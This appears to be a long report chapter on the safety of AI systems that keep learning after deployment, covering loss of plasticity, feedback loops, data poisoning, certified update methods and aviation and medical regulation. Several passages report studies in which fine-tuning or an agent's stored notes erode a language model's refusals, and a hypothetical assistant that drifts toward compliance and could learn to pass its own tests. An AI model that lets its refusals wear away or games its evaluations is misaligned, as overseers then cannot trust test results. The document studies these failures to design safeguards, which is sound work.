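A network that trains for long enough can also lose its ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network on a long series of equally hard tasks. In each task, they trained it to tell two kinds of photographed object apart, such as cats and houses, then tested it on unseen pictures of the same two kinds. Forgetting earlier tasks could not lower the score, because each test covered only the pair the network had just learned. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did no better than a linear network, a much simpler kind that only adds up weighted inputs.

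A second experiment compared continued training with training from scratch. The researchers trained a network to recognise 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time and keeping the old ones in the training data. The earlier training improved accuracy at first but began to reduce it after 40 kinds. By the end, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same images.

The third experiment used a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk. When the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, a standard learning method worked until the first change and then did worse and worse. With constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. In this experiment, continued training was enough to make the system lose a skill it had learned, even when its environment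 stayed the same.

Most units in the failing networks had become inactive, leaving fewer to contribute to new learning. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues have since traced the failure to the start of a new task, when the error surface loses most of its useful curvature and gradient steps stop working well. Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss of plasticity, partly by resetting a few little-used units at each step (the next section covers such methods), so it is not inherent in neural networks. They did not test large language models because that would have cost too much.

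The bus company would find this failure hard to predict, because a detector that learns on the road could pass its tests on familiar objects for years and then fail to learn what an electric scooter looks like.

### Learning from data the system has shaped

A system that learns in use can also influence its own training data. Suppose every uneventful drive counts as evidence that the bus detector was right. If the detector misses a pedestrian who jumps out of the way, the image enters the training data as an empty road. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which the training data depend on decisions based on the model's earlier predictions.

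Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, police patrol there, and the crimes they observe become data for the next prediction. An early mathematical analysis of this feedback loop, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017), proved that a model of the process can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. Including crimes reported by residents weakened the loop, and correcting the data before they reached the software removed it.

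In intensive care, feedback can make a retrained model too pessimistic or too optimistic. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the hypothetical case of a model that predicts 9% survival for a certain group of patients with lung failure. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, so these patients go without and die. The retrained model then predicts 0% survival. In the opposite case, a model warns of septic shock, doctors treat the patient in time, and no shock follows. The warning then looks like a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate the better the treatment works. Retraining on such cases would teach the model to give fewer warnings.

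HealthDay (2023) describes a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 critical care admissions, in which a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39% of its specificity after retraining. Specificity here is the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's warning that a deployed model can disrupt other models as well as its own successors. Freezing a model therefore doesn't protect it from feedback, because its own warnings, or another model's, can still change what happens to the patients it scores.

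Poisoning is deliberate interference with the data a system learns from. A misleading input can make a frozen detector err on that input, but it can also change the parameters of a detector that learns in use, causing errors on other inputs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how biased or hostile data can cause gradual drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any one step. A daily check that compares each version with the one before and allows a loss of 0.1 points could let through a loss of 36 points in a year. Comparing each version with the one that passed the original assessment would catch the accumulated loss, if the test covers the behaviour under attack.

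### Safety training that later training weakens

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. The refusals depend on the same parameters as the model's other behaviour, and further training on harmless material can weaken them. In *SafeTune* (2026), a small model refused 87.0% of a standard set of harmful requests before it was trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and 57.5% afterwards. Its score on medical questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a developer who checked only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

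*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training on only 100 ordinary examples made models comply with more than half of a set of harmful requests, none of which had succeeded before. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with the safety training reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The formula for one small step therefore helps to explain how bad the erosion gets. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several proposed reasons why refusals are fragile: safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, it depends on a small share of the parameters, and further training tends to pull the model back towards what it learned from its much larger original data.

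*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that this erosion is a structural property of further training. The risk does seem to be structural, but further training does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Three medical families had become less safe, but another, UltraMedical, was consistently safer.

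Developers have less control over the training data when a system trains itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained on tasks the models themselves generated, and found lower safety scores in all of them. When the researchers ran this kind of training for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps, scores tended to fall throughout.

They also found a large effect without changing the parameters. A coding agent worked through three rounds of software problems and stored the strategies it had used. With those notes available, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *SEABench* (2026) studies the same kind of failure, in which a lasting change that helps with one task causes unsafe behaviour in another.

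*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, imagines CodeBot, a programming assistant that passes its safety tests and then updates its parameters from users' reactions. Some users object to refusals, most of them for legitimate reasons. If CodeBot learns to satisfy them, it will refuse less often over thousands of conversations, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the test report no longer describes the model in use.

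Continuous testing might also teach CodeBot how to pass the tests. The essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before it is automatically retested, but acknowledges that there is no mature way to set such limits. It also notes that the leading language models did not yet learn this way by January 2026. CodeBot is hypothetical, but experiments by Shao and colleagues make its gradual loss of refusals plausible. The essay treats memory as less of a problem because someone can delete a harmful document. This does make memory easier to repair, but the coding agent's results show that stored notes can substantially weaken refusals before anyone thinks to delete them.

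### What freezing costs

Even a frozen system is not safe to leave alone, because its performance can decline with age. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports an early broad test that paired four standard kinds of model with 32 datasets on hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and weather. For each pair, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments, training the model on one year of data and testing it at a later date. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 pairs, even though the researchers had excluded data with abrupt changes. Some models stayed accurate for years, and one failed suddenly after a good first year while a different model remained accurate on the same data. *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly cautions that 91% is not an estimate of how many medical tools will decay.

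On more recent hospital data, a forecasting model became much less accurate when it was not retrained. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital to forecast how many emergency patients would need a bed. They ran a model through five years of past records, either leaving it frozen or retraining it at fixed intervals. In 2019, the frozen model's daily forecast was off by an average of 2.73 beds. By 2024 the error was 10.6 beds, in a hospital that admitted about 38 of these patients a day. With weekly retraining it was about 1.8 beds.

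| Retraining | Average daily error over five years (beds) |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The problem would have looked smaller on a common accuracy measure, which scores how well a model ranks patients by their likelihood of admission. The frozen model's score fell only from 0.852 to 0.799, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its probabilities had become too low, and the bed forecast is the sum of those probabilities.

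*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) found a similar pattern in four clinical systems that a healthcare organisation used unchanged for 18 to 24 months. Over the first six months, a sepsis model's ranking score fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, but its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86. The slope is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right and lower when predictions are too extreme. After those six months, the ranking score averaged 0.75 and the calibration slope averaged 0.69.

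Not all of this decay is a reason to retrain. Kopanitsa found that it was associated more with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients, so repairing a data feed may be better than teaching a model to work without it. Some of the sepsis model's decline could also come from doctors acting on its alerts, in which case retraining might make it worse. The Perth simulation could not show such an effect, because its forecasts never reached the hospital's staff. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* notes that the evidence for automated retraining still comes largely from past records and simulations.

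### Which harms come from learning

Changing a system can cause forgetting, regressions and weakened safety training, while a system left unchanged can decay as its surroundings change. Feedback can harm both changed and unchanged systems. The severity of each harm also depends on whether anyone could find it before the system is used.

| Harm | Frozen system | Retrained and tested before release | Learning in use |
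|---|---|---|---|
| Decay as conditions change | Can grow until replacement | Can grow until the next version | Smaller if learning keeps up |
| Forgetting, regressions, weaker refusals | None from training, though an agent's memory can weaken refusals | Tests can find some before release | Can affect users before anyone tests for them |
| Loss of plasticity | None | Avoidable by training from scratch | Can build up over long use |
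| Feedback and poisoning | Can distort outcomes or single decisions | Can enter the next version, but staff can screen the data | Can enter the parameters immediately |

The Perth results suggest that when conditions change over months, periodic retraining can avoid most of the decay and still leave time for tests. The case for learning in use is stronger where conditions change faster than anyone can retrain and test, as when the floor under a walking robot becomes slippery. But in that setting, the standard method tested by Dohare and colleagues got worse with each change.

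## Updating a system under a guarantee

A system that keeps changing can still meet a fixed requirement if every version it can reach satisfies that requirement. Engineers can limit which versions are reachable, test each new version before it takes over, or exclude the most safety-critical parts from learning. These methods all slow learning or limit what the system can learn, and they depend on test data that may not cover conditions the system encounters later.

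### Regions of safe parameters

The toy detector with two weights can illustrate a limit on which versions training can reach. It scores a lamp post in clear weather at w₁ + w₂ and a pedestrian in fog at w₁, so it ignores lamp posts in clear weather whenever w₁ + w₂ is at most one half. Training that keeps w₁ + w₂ at or below one half preserves this behaviour, whatever the new data contain.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply the idea to neural networks. They choose a measure of failure φ, such as the share of wrong answers on an existing task, and a limit δ. They then look for a connected region T of parameter settings that contains the current one and satisfies

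average φ(θ) ≤ δ for every θ in T

If the current model meets the limit, a region containing only that model is valid but allows no update. The method therefore looks for the largest region it can prove safe. Searching every possible shape is intractable, so the experiments use boxes, which set a lower and upper bound on each parameter.

To check a box, a program passes these limits through the network layer by layer to get a range for each output that holds for every setting in the box. For each test image, it then compares the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible score for each of the others. If the score for the right class is still higher, every version in the box classifies that image correctly. This takes at most four times as much computing as an ordinary run of the network.

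The search for a large box maximises

size(T) + λ(δ − worst-case average φ over T)

by alternately adjusting the limits and the penalty λ, which grows while the worst case exceeds δ. A last calculation certifies the finished box. After that, developers can train with any data and any algorithm, as long as they move each parameter that leaves its range [L, U] back to the nearest limit:

θ ← min(max(θ, L), U)

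Even poisoned training data cannot push the model below the guaranteed accuracy on the protected task, because the box does not depend on the new data.

The toy detector also shows how restricting updates to a safe box can limit performance. Suppose both weights start at 0. Weights of 1 and −1 would find pedestrians in fog and ignore lamp posts, but any box containing both this setting and the starting point would also contain (1, 0), which reports every lamp post as a pedestrian. In any safe box around the starting point, w₁ stays at or below one half, so the detector never learns to find pedestrians in fog. If the weights had started at 0 and −1, a box that held w₂ at −1 could have let w₁ rise to 1.5, and the detector could have learned to find pedestrians in fog and ignore lamp posts.

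The choice of box made a similar difference in the experiments. One network learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then had to learn two more inside a certified box. With the basic search, its accuracy on the new digits was 20%. Using a small sample of the new data to decide which 82.5% of the parameters to freeze raised it to 73%, but freezing 95% reduced it to 7% or less. Without a preview of the new data, the best result was 39%. Larger boxes were not always more useful, since the search tended to widen the limits of parameters that barely affected the output. The method therefore also saved boxes from early in the search.

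Over longer series of tasks with digits and photographs, the method mostly matched standard ways of limiting forgetting and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. In another experiment, hate-speech classifiers built on five commercial and open text models learned from five new datasets. Some became slightly less accurate on the new data than they might have been, but all kept a useful guaranteed minimum accuracy on the original data. That experiment trained only a final layer. The calculated ranges widen with every layer, so the early layers of a deep network can end up practically frozen. On a small network, certified training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

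The proof covers every version in the box, but it depends on a sample of test cases. With N independent cases, the measured worst-case error must be at least √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) below δ to give confidence 1 − β. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.2 percentage points, far too coarse for a target of one failure in ten million hours.

The rule of three can give a better guarantee when there are no errors. If no version in the box fails on any of N independent cases, the failure probability is below 3/N for all of them. The bus company could then reuse the same 30 million hours of recordings for every version in the box, instead of restarting the count after each update. But even the worst version in the box would have to make no mistakes in all those hours, and for a deep network such a box might be too small to allow any learning.

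The limit applies to average error, so an updated system could stay inside the box and still get every foggy image wrong. The company can set a separate limit for fog if it has foggy test images. The proof does not limit error in conditions missing from the test data.

### Updates that must pass a test

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, uses a statistical test, which doesn't require any proof about the inside of a network. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm uses recorded data to search for a better policy (a rule for choosing actions) and returns one that falls below the minimum with probability at most δ.

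"Seldonian" algorithms extend this to any harm the user can measure. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named them after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. If a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from data D, and g measures undesirable behaviour so that values above zero are unacceptable, the algorithm must satisfy

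Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the usual procedure to language models. The algorithm splits the data in two and uses one part to choose a candidate model. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm that holds with probability 1 − δ. If that bound is acceptable, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the owner can keep the old model.

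Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tested the approach on simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. An ordinary learning algorithm often returned policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy. It needed three to six months of data to improve on the initial treatment, so a patient would stay on the old doses until then.

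*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a similar rule for a self-driving car. The car switches to a candidate policy only if the lower confidence limit on the candidate's performance is above the current policy's estimated performance. The rule does not account for error in the estimate for the current policy, so the true confidence may be lower than stated.

An update can easily pass a test of average performance despite many regressions. The two detectors compared earlier differed on 800 of 10,000 images, with the new version correct on 500 of them and the old version correct on the other 300. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of at least 500 gains would be less than one in a trillion. The new version therefore passes comfortably despite its 300 regressions.

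A Seldonian constraint can address this by defining g as, for example, the new version's miss rate in fog minus the old version's. The user has to anticipate the problem with fog, because Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not deal with harms the user never considered. With too few foggy images, the algorithm will return "No Solution Found". The guarantee also assumes that the mix of cases in use will match the mix in the test data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that another algorithm has already trained.

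### Small losses that add up

A 5% chance of error is modest for one test, but it adds up over a year of weekly tests. If every candidate were slightly worse than the version in use, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one would pass in 52 weeks would be 93%. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects that paper's bound on the total error probability over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ at 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

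A worse version can also pass without any statistical error. A test for "no worse" usually allows a small margin, because no finite sample can show that two versions are exactly equal. In drug trials, each new drug can be slightly worse than the last and still fall within the margin, so after several trials the newest drug can be much worse than the first. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers make pre-approved types of changes. They simulated a diagnostic model scored on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update could lose up to 5 points on one measure if it improved the other. Each proposed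 update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better. The measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower.

| Approval rule | Average updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
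| Compare with the first model only | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved model, under an error budget | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing candidates only with the first model worked here, but it can lose later gains. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Performance started at about 70% on both measures. Comparing only with the first model led to about 42 approved updates and a final performance of 75%, while comparing with every approved model under an error budget led to 80%.

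### Error budgets

An error budget limits the combined chance of wrong approvals instead of the chance in each test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set out a general version, named after a theoretical machine that changes its own program only when it can prove the change useful. If test k approves a version that is no better with probability at most α_k, the probability of ever approving one is at most the sum of all the α_k. Setting

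α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

keeps that sum at δ however long the series goes on. With a total budget of 5%, the first weekly test may use 2.5%, and the 52nd only about 0.002%.

Later updates therefore need more evidence. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues show that a candidate with a true gain of μ passes with probability at least 1 − β if the number of paired test cases exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

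The bus company would need about 51,000 images in the first week and 105,000 in the 52nd to give a detector that is truly two points better an 80% chance of passing. Sharper tests need far fewer images. The number required grows slowly over the weeks because it depends on the logarithm of α_k, whereas halving the gain quadruples it. Tests therefore become harder to pass as a system matures, mainly because its updates bring smaller gains.

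Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. They restored this error budget as old tests left the window, because a budget that is never restored eventually becomes too small to allow any approvals. The limit reduced performance most clearly when the proposed models were improving as data accumulated. Average sensitivity over the whole run was then 92% if every update went through, 83% under the error budget and 57% with no updates. The first two ended at almost the same level, so the budget mainly delayed the benefit.

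The budget failed when the ranking of the models kept changing. In one such simulation, it approved updates that looked better only at the time, and it ended at 63% on both measures, while the original model ended at 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantee requires independent data from the same distribution throughout, and looks for policies that tolerate shifts. For long-running products, Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

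Recent experiments with AI agents show how much a gate's strictness matters. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds without retraining the underlying model. A gate that accepted any update with a higher validation score raised final performance by about 23.6 points on average, but 46% of the updates it accepted brought no improvement on separate test data. With the paper's error budget, that share fell to 3% and the average gain was 24.8 points. Of two stricter gates, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all runs.

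Here a moderate gate gave both more reliable updates and better final performance than the permissive gate, so the permissive gate was below the trade-off frontier. However, the formal guarantee was much weaker than the result. It ensured only that, in expectation, at most 30% of accepted updates would lose 10 points or more, which would be useless for a pedestrian detector.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studied a gate that classifies updates as safe or unsafe from measured features, when the two groups overlap in those features. Scrivens proved that under the usual kinds of shrinking error budget, the expected number of good updates accepted stays finite even if the series of updates never ends. In one example, with a million proposed updates and a total budget of one expected error, the gate could accept at most about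 87 good updates, while a gate that required a proof of safety could accept about 500,000.

The theorem assumes that the evidence about each update stays about equally informative. A company can avoid this assumption by collecting more test data for each later update, but it has to pay for the data. The comparison also depends on finding proofs, which is hard for a large network.

An accepted update can also change the data used to judge the next one, for instance when a more cautious bus encounters different traffic. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a method that widens its safety margin when the current version's results start to drift. The paper does not prove that the whole procedure is safe, and the method may reject every update indefinitely.

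### Fixed and learning parts

These tests are worth little if the learning system can alter them. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluation program, access to the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidates cannot change. If developers change this layer or the performance target, they need a new argument for its validity, because old certificates do not authorise the change.

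*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea et al., 2023) describes a US Navy design of this kind, intended for cameras that track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers. Several image classifiers each have an active set of weights that keeps learning and a reserved set. New weights replace the reserved ones only if the new weights meet the safety and performance standards and the reserved ones either fail them or, if the operator has chosen to maximise performance, do worse than the new ones. The operator can also require a person to approve each replacement. A monitor checks for forgetting on a stored test set and can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down.

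The Navy researchers tried parts of the design on small images of rotated digits. A classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees got every digit right at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% right at 90 to 120. Retraining and replacing the weights kept the system useful well beyond its original range when the rotation changed slowly, but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. The monitor had no correct labels to check live images against, so it relied on confidence scores, which had tracked accuracy in the tests but may not do so under conditions new to the classifiers.

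In a split design, the guarantee covers only the fixed part. After each update, developers need new evidence that the fixed part will catch the learning part's new mistakes, as they would with any other unchanged monitor.

Staged release can provide some of the missing evidence before anyone is at risk. The bus company could first run a new detector alongside the old one, without letting it control the bus, while staff check the cases where the two disagree. Staff would miss any error that both detectors made. The company would also learn how other road users respond to the new detector only at a later stage, when it controls a few buses.

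Rollback means reinstating an earlier version when a new one performs poorly. It restores the old parameters exactly, so the old test evidence applies again if conditions have not changed. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring a saved model may not recover the resources already spent or the opportunities missed. On the buses, it also would not undo an injury or remove from the training data any images that the faulty version had mislabelled.

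Rollback also requires somebody to notice the fault, and a rare fault would usually not show up in a week of driving, even across the whole bus fleet. Rollback is therefore much better suited to faults with frequent early signs.

### When a world model changes

The Navy design also includes a world model, which generates images the system is likely to encounter so that engineers can predict when the system will fail. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026) use the term more narrowly, for a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. They warn that errors in such a model can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates. For example, a robot's internal state might no longer include a hidden obstacle. The model would then predict a clear path, and the planner would choose it. If the robot later learns from the result, the error can affect the next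 version.

Better average predictions are not enough to renew a safety argument, because a model that predicts only rewards may not distinguish a situation where an action is safe from one where it is unsafe. Engineers need to renew different evidence depending on how the system uses the world model, and Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses.

| Use of the world model | What to test again after an update |
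|---|---|
| Planning during operation | The planner with the new model, since it may now choose different actions |
| Training a policy on imagined experience | The policy, if engineers retrain it; otherwise it can keep errors learned from the old model |
| Evaluating another system | Earlier test results that relied on the old model's predictions |

A world model used as an evaluator also has to be sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. If both learn from the same faulty data, the world model can predict safe outcomes for the same actions that the data wrongly made look safe.

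### One requirement for every reachable version

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for considering all reachable versions of a system together. A standard guarantee in learning theory is that, with enough data, a model will do nearly as well on new cases as on its training cases, whatever distribution the data come from. The paper proves that this guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the whole family of models the system can reach has limited capacity, meaning roughly that its members can only fit patterns up to some level of complexity. It suggests accepting a change only if the change improves validation results by a set margin and keeps capacity below a set limit.

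For the bus company, the choice of guarantee largely determines whether each bus can learn separately. If each of 1,000 buses produced its own update every week, the company would run 52,000 tests a year. Splitting a 5% error budget equally among them would allow each test about a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly approving an update, and a single bus would rarely collect enough labelled examples in 70 hours to pass such a strict test. The company would do better to pool the data, train one candidate and test it once, as in versioned updating.

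A proved region would let the detector on each bus learn separately, because one proof covers all 1,000 detectors. The detectors could adapt only within that region, and the guarantee would cover only the conditions in its test data. If those data included no electric scooters, a detector could learn to recognise scooters without falling below its guaranteed performance on the original cases, but the guarantee would not cover how well it recognised scooters.

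## Civil rules for systems that change after approval

A company needs a regulator's permission to update a safety-critical system, even under an error budget or inside a proved region. Regulators can approve each version separately, approve a list of changes in advance, or approve the manufacturer's procedure for making changes. Aviation authorities mostly approve versions, the American medical device regulator has begun to approve lists, and the United Nations rules for road vehicles rely heavily on approved procedures. Few of these rules allow a system to learn while in use.

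### American aviation

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen systems. These regulations specify results and let the designer choose the method. Equipment must perform its intended function, and the designer must reduce the risk from its failures to an acceptable level. ACAS X, the newest collision avoidance standard for aircraft, already uses risk models developed with machine learning, whereas the older standard used logic that engineers designed around particular scenarios. The ACAS X logic does not change in flight, so an assessor can test exactly what the aircraft will carry.

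The FAA lacks guidance on how to prove that a learned component meets those regulations. In its 2024 roadmap, it proposes to agree on criteria with individual manufacturers in papers for each project, and to turn them into general guidance later. It also plans to start where failures do the least harm. Aviation engineers assign each function one of five levels based on the worst effect of its failure, and require stricter development at higher levels. A fault that causes loss of control would be catastrophic in an airliner, but the FAA thinks the second-lowest level may be enough for such a fault in a small drone.

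Each retrained version needs its own safety assurance, but the FAA considers frequent updates useful because data collected in service reveal faults quickly and show how urgently they need fixing. It therefore asks for assurance methods that are "sufficient and proportional" to a revision. That wording suggests a small revision might need less evidence than a new product, but the roadmap gives no way to judge whether a retraining is small. For example, the toy detector that began reporting lamp posts as pedestrians had changed in only one of its two weights.

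The FAA distinguishes learning systems from learned ones by whether the designer directly controls the algorithm. This distinction matters legally as well as technically, because aviation rules hold the designer responsible for how a system performs. The FAA also avoids describing AI in human terms because, in its view, doing so blurs who is responsible. If a landing aid adapted itself to one airline's routes after delivery, its designer would be responsible for behaviour they had neither chosen nor tested.

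The FAA's 2024 roadmap does not ban systems that change after approval. It names two ways to assure them: building the checks into the operating environment or into the learning process. It also suggests that they may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification. But the work is a low priority. The FAA thought that harmonised methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, with focused research. It expected assurance for systems that keep learning to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, and gave no date for a method that manufacturers could use.

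### European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards written rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed but not yet binding specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them under their supervision (Level 2). Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A further proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

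EASA's position on learning is clearer than the FAA's. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that continuous or online learning during operations is "not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Manufacturers are to train offline and introduce new models through controlled, documented changes. In-service monitoring must then detect any drop in performance. EASA describes the restriction as one of several deliberate boundaries that keep innovation manageable.

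EASA seems to handle systems that learn online by excluding them from scope. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site for drone operators, the first specification excludes these systems and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. An exclusion is slightly weaker than a prohibition because a later edition can lift it without reversing a principle. For a manufacturer today the effect is much the same, because the specifications offer no way to show that a system that learns online complies.

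Under the proposal, even a frozen AI system may not perform a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft, however good its test results are. For other functions, the required assurance depends on how severe and how likely the harm is. 120magl gives the example of automated taxiing, which might fall in the middle of five hazard classes. The maker could teach the system to recognise a new kind of runway sign by collecting images from the fleet, retraining the model on the ground, testing it on separate data and releasing it as a documented change, but an aircraft could not learn the sign for itself.

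EASA published a broader document, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, on 3 June 2026. The paper, which EASA opened for comment, sets out the agency's thinking ahead of any rule. This issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its parameters according to the rewards they bring. Engineers can train a system this way in a simulator and freeze its parameters before release, in which case the FAA would call it a learned system. Guidance on reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a frozen system may do without allowing it to change in use. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in flight. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still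 listed configuration control among the evidence it expects. Configuration control means tracking exactly which version is installed, which would be hard if each aircraft changed its own parameters.

Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents the system prevents. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the concept paper's opening chapters, describes the paper's proposed credit for "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its maker could meet an assurance requirement one level lower than usual. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. Manufacturers could also gather evidence from shadow operations, in which the system runs on real data without being in control.

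Such a credit would give task performance some weight in approval and help systems that warn of dangers pilots otherwise miss. It would also complicate updates, because a retrained version that prevents fewer accidents than the approved one may no longer provide the benefit that justified lighter assurance, even though nothing has failed.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems need certification to the same standards as any other system in civil aviation, and that labelling a system "AI" is no reason to accept less control or understanding. It also wants periodic reassessment, and says that companies should use pilots' data only with the pilots' collective consent and within the scope of the originally certified system. Under a strict reading, that last condition would restrict even offline retraining, because the next version learns from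 data collected in service.

Approval of more autonomous systems is some way off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect any Level 2 system to be approved before 2035, or any fully autonomous Level 3 system before 2050. AI has progressed fast enough in 2026 that both dates look cautious as forecasts of what systems will be able to do, though they may still be realistic for when anyone can assure them.

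### Medical devices with a plan for change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes described in a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer can submit along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without another review.

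In guidance published in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to include three parts in a predetermined change control plan. The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release it. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

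Take an invented product that examines head scans and moves suspected brain bleeds to the front of the radiologist's queue. The FDA has reviewed it for scanners of makes A and B. The plan lists two changes:

- retraining on new scans, up to twice a year, to find more bleeds or raise fewer false alarms;
- extending the software to scanners of make C.

The protocol requires test scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The lower 95% confidence limit must be at least 90% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity, and the software must meet the sensitivity requirement separately on each make of scanner. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer identifies the main danger as an overall improvement that hides a decline on one make, and cites the separate requirements as the safeguard.

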